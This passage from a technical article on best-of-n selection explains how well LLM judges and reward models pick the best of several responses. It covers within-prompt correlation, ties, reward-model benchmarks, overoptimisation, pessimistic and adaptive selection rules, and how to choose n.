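Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, which made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's ratings. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones, but recognising an easy prompt doesn't help to choose between four responses to it. After subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

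Ties made the picks worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings and rated two responses to the same prompt equally 67% of the time. On 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top rating, so the pick among them was random.

Five judges rated a smaller sample of 500 prompts.

| judge | overall correlation | correlation within prompts | recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
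| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts for every judge. It still ranked the five judges correctly by recovery, while the correlation within prompts swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges are too few to be sure, but the overall correlation may be less misleading for choosing between judges than for deciding whether a judge is good enough.

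In theory, recovery should be close to the correlation within prompts. Suppose scores and true qualities are both normally distributed, with correlation ρ within each prompt. A response whose score is one standard deviation above average then has an expected quality ρ standard deviations above average. The highest of n scores is, on average, as many standard deviations above the mean as the highest of n qualities, so recovery is exactly ρ for any n. For GPT-5 this predicts 27%, compared with the measured 21%, and ties probably explain part of the shortfall.

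The prediction can also fail badly. In a test on 24 prompts where one model wrote all four responses, as in ordinary best-of-n selection, GPT-4.1-mini had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but a recovery of only 2.2%. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason to measure the picks directly.

Easy comparisons can hide these weaknesses. The data also contained a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, and including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four responses.

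The evidence on whether pairwise judging helps is mixed. In the 7,000 pairs described earlier, asking GPT-5 to directly compare the two responses reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four candidates, adding up the available pairwise verdicts raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3% on 3,741 prompts, but almost none of these prompts had verdicts on all six pairs.

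Judges in Landesberg's test did worse when they compared all six pairs than when they rated responses separately. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, while the judges processed more than twice as much text. GPT-5's separate ratings did much better here than in the main experiment, so the two tests must differ in more than the method of judging. Pairwise judging seems most likely to help when separate ratings produce many ties, and a small trial on the intended task can show whether it helps.

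### How well benchmarks predict selection

A developer who can't run such a test may have to rely on a published benchmark. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to resemble selection more closely than older benchmarks do. On most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

In a test of whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models select responses, 113 models each picked from 16 responses to every prompt in seven other test sets, which covered mathematics, code, factual questions and following instructions. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87. The benchmark's factuality questions were the best single predictor, and its mathematics questions were especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding.

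Two details make the 0.87 correlation less reassuring. The responses came from a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Malik and colleagues tried stronger generators, but too many of the 16 responses were correct to distinguish reward models by their picks. The correlation may therefore be lower for the strong generators that people now use. A wide range of reward models also makes a high correlation easier to obtain, just as unhelpful responses did for GPT-5.

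Their detailed results for 17 reward models allow a comparison with other benchmarks. Preference Proxy Evaluations (Frick and colleagues, 2024) has one part based on human votes and another based on answers that a program can check. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and ignore style. In its own experiment, models with higher scores also picked better answers in code and mathematics. Three of the 17 models were deliberately made poor by training them on reversed preferences. The table gives correlations between benchmark scores and final results, calculated from the published figures.

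| benchmark | best-of-16, all 17 models | best-of-16, without the three poor models | reinforcement learning, without the three poor models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 | −0.71 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench (the first version) | 0.95 | 0.43 | −0.81 |

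All five benchmarks identify terrible reward models. Among the other 14, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) predicted the picks best, but with so few models the ranking of the benchmarks is uncertain. PPE's correctness part also has an advantage because two of the seven test sets, MATH and IFEval, are among its sources. Comparing ranks reduces the influence of a few extreme models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) does this with 20 reward models that each pick from 16 responses.

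The last column covers reinforcement learning rather than selection, and its negative correlations don't mean that better reward models are harmful. Nine of the 14 reward models shared both their origin and their training prompts with the language model being trained. Training with each of the nine raised the language model's score from 54.1 to about 60, even though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 69. Three others, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores and made the best picks, but training with them raised the score to only 54.5 to 56.4. A benchmark that helps in choosing a reward model for selection can therefore be misleading when choosing one for training.

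Benchmarks and selection tests that check only the final answer can also miss what the user cares about. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, studied decisions that apply written rules to a case, such as whether to reject a claim. On average, 40% of the correct answers they could assess had missing or inconsistent grounds. The best of seventeen existing judges and reward models scored a fully justified correct answer above a poorly justified one only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained to recognise complete justifications reached 69%. Its picks were better justified on average than those of two models trained only on whether answers were correct, at every number of candidates above one.

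### Why the top score becomes less trustworthy

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, because a response is more likely to come first if the error in its score is positive. Suppose true quality and the error both have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. With n = 4 candidates, the top score averages 1.46, but the true quality of that response averages only 0.73. With n = 16, the figures are 2.50 and 1.25. Increasing n raises both the overestimate and the true quality of the chosen response.

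More candidates can make the pick worse if large errors are more common than this among the highest scores. Suppose 99% of responses have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% are worthless, but contain something that makes the reward model give them the top score of 1. If any such flawed response is among the n candidates, the system picks it. The chance that there is none is 0.99^n, and the best of n ordinary responses has an average quality of n/(n + 1), so the expected quality of the pick is

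0.99^n × n/(n + 1).

| n | chance of a flawed pick | average score of the pick | average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Quality peaks at n = 9 or 10 and then falls, while the average score keeps rising. This reward model orders 98% of random pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would do little to reveal the problem.

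Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this rise and fall in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and it is still called overoptimisation. Researchers have since tried to establish when it happens and whether a different selection rule can prevent it.

### When more samples hurt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved an upper limit on the regret of best-of-n selection. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and measuring quality from 0 to 1, the limit is

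C/n + √n × ε.

Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model's scores on the generator's responses. The coverage, C, measures how rarely the generator writes the responses that an ideal model would. If 20% of the generator's responses are correct and the ideal model writes only those, in the same proportions, C is 5.

As n grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good response, while the second rises because selection concentrates on the reward model's errors. Best-of-n can't output any response more than n times as often as the generator writes it, so the mean squared error among the picks is at most n × ε² and the average error is at most √n × ε. In the example with flawed responses, ε is 0.1, so the average error at n = 16 can't exceed 0.4. The measured value is 0.15.

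The best n balances the two terms, but it depends on C and ε, which vary from prompt to prompt and are usually unknown to the user. Even with the best n, best-of-n has a regret of about ε^(2/3) on some problems where another method could achieve about ε. If ε is 0.001, these regrets are about 0.01 and 0.001, again leaving out constants.

Huang and colleagues propose selecting a response at random, in proportion to a weight based on its score, instead of always taking the one with the top score. The weight is zero below a cutoff and rises linearly with the score above it. A parameter β determines the cutoff, and the method can't select any response more than about 1/β times as often as the generator writes it, however large n is. They call the method pessimistic because it limits how much a very high score can count.

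In the same example, with a cutoff of 0.8 and a very large n, flawed responses make up 1% of the candidates and have full weight. Ordinary responses above the cutoff make up 19.8% and have half weight on average, which is equivalent to 9.9% at full weight. The system therefore picks a flawed response about 9% of the time (1/10.9). Its picks have an average quality of 0.85, slightly higher than best-of-n achieves at its best n.

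With a suitable β, the method's regret is at most a constant times √C × ε, and no method can guarantee substantially better. For a fixed β, this kind of guarantee holds as n grows, so performance can fall, but not below the guaranteed level. However, the method needs more samples, in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3), and someone still has to choose β.

In experiments with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, the pessimistic method's advantage over best-of-n depended on the reward model. On GSM8K's school maths problems, with responses from the small model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single response when it used the weakest reward model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the three tasks were within the margin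 of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192.

They suspect that their method's advantage is hard to see on right-or-wrong tasks, because their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal when all correct answers are equally good. The advantage should be larger where quality has many levels, as it does for proofs, but they did not test that.

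### Later replies

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that neither rule is right for every prompt. Their theory favours strong selection when high scores are rare, because finding one is a large improvement. When many responses score close to the maximum, there is less to gain from strong selection and errors matter more, so they favour the pessimistic rule. For each prompt, their method estimates which case applies from the highest scores and adjusts the selection rule.

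In their experiments with up to 1,024 candidates, best-of-n eventually got worse and the pessimistic method stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher quality than the pessimistic one without best-of-n's later decline. But Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate can be very noisy with fewer than 50 samples. With the 8 or 16 candidates typical of many systems, it would be based on only the top two to four scores, too few to be reliable.

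*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises the method of Huang and colleagues as too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike. The paper's method still picks the response with the highest score, but first subtracts a penalty from each score. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The penalty is proportional to the network's error on the new response, which tends to be large when the response is unlike those the network learned from. The table gives the percentage of correct picks among responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

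| selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward model, at its best n | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| reward model, n = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| reward model minus penalty, n = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| smallest penalty, ignoring the reward model, n = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the damage on all three sets of problems, even though the network learned only from responses to GSM8K problems. But on two of them, ignoring the reward model's score and taking the most typical response worked best. The reward model was evidently so poor there that almost any limit on its influence would help. These results don't show how much a penalty would improve a good reward model.

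### Choosing n

The exact averages described earlier give the quality of the pick for every n from the same set of responses. A developer can plot this curve on held-out prompts and choose the smallest n beyond which the gain no longer justifies generating more responses. The gains shrink quickly even without overoptimisation. Under the normal model, a selector with a correlation of 0.27 within prompts gains 0.28 standard deviations of quality with 4 candidates, 0.48 with 16 and 0.63 with 64, so the last 48 responses add only 0.15.

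The curve for all prompts together can hide a decline on some of them, so separate curves for different kinds of request are worth plotting. The developer should also measure the final system on new prompts. If one of 20 combinations of reward model, n and β did best on the first set, part of its lead is probably luck, because the highest of 20 noisy scores tends to be too high.

### Signs of a failing selector

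If the average score of the picks keeps rising with n while their true quality falls, the likely problem is overoptimisation. The simplest remedy is to lower n. A pessimistic rule or a penalty for unusual responses may allow a larger n, but needs tuning on prompts whose responses have known quality. It also helps for people to read some of the highest-scoring bad responses. If these share a flaw, such as a confident tone or a particular format, they can serve as training examples for the next reward model.

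If responses often tie for the top score, the system is choosing partly at random. To break ties, the judge can compare the tied responses directly or rate them again. When Landesberg averaged five ratings per response, the share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99% to 29%, and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rating only the top two responses again, and only when their scores were close, achieved most of the accuracy gain with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

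A high overall correlation with low recovery usually means that the selector is better at recognising easy prompts than good responses. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help if it preserves their order. In Landesberg's test, such recalibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. To distinguish better between responses to the same prompt, the selector needs a stronger judge or training on such comparisons. If pairwise accuracy is high but regret is large, the training data should include more pairs of strong responses.

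When candidates come from several language models, the selector may favour one model's responses for reasons unrelated to their quality. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank responses from their own base model, or its relatives, higher than other reward models do. This bias would show up in a comparison of how often the selector picks each language model's response with how often that response is actually the best. One remedy is to use a reward model built on an unrelated base model.

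Sometimes the selector is adequate on most prompts but fails on a few, which a stronger judge or a person could check. Landesberg tested ways of choosing which prompts to check, with checks on a quarter of 500 prompts. Choosing the prompts where the top two scores were closest achieved only 5% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Asking the judge for a range around each score and choosing the prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26%.

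Recovery can be high while the output is hardly better than a single response. In that case the candidates are too similar or all poor, so a better selector can't add much. The developer should try a stronger or more varied generator, or generate only one response.
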